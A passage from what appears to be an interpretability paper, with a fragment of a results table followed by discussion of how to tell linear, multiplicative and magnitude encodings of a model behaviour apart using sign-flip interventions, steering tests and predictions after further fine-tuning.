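|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20% | 19% | 2% |
| Linear plus pairwise products | 62% | 58% | 4% |
| Eight-layer network | 69% | 24% | 61% |

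The eight-layer map scores best on familiar topics, but it is not evidence of a nonlinear encoding, because it does nearly as well without the behaviour and loses most of its effect on new topics. The map with products is credible evidence of a nonlinear encoding, provided that a linear patch needs many more directions to match it.

Accuracy on new prompts can't distinguish between two accounts that both predict it. In the largest recurrent networks, for example, linear and magnitude edits both worked. The investigator then needs an intervention for which the accounts predict different results. If a behaviour depends on the product of two coordinates, reversing the sign of one should switch it on or off, while reversing both should leave it unchanged. No account in which the log odds are a weighted sum of the two coordinates predicts that pattern for all four states. For a magnitude code,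 the scales fitted on the first six positions should predict how large an edit the seventh requires. The steering test on times of day was a check of this kind, and the continuous ring failed it.

Geiger and colleagues reach a similar standard through philosophical argument. They accept that a network may implement an algorithm under some contrived map, but they want an explanation that lets them predict what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs and after further training. Fine-tuned models are convenient for testing predictions about further training. The investigator can freeze the map, train the model a little further on related data, and use the mapped coordinates to predict which prompts will then elicit the behaviour.
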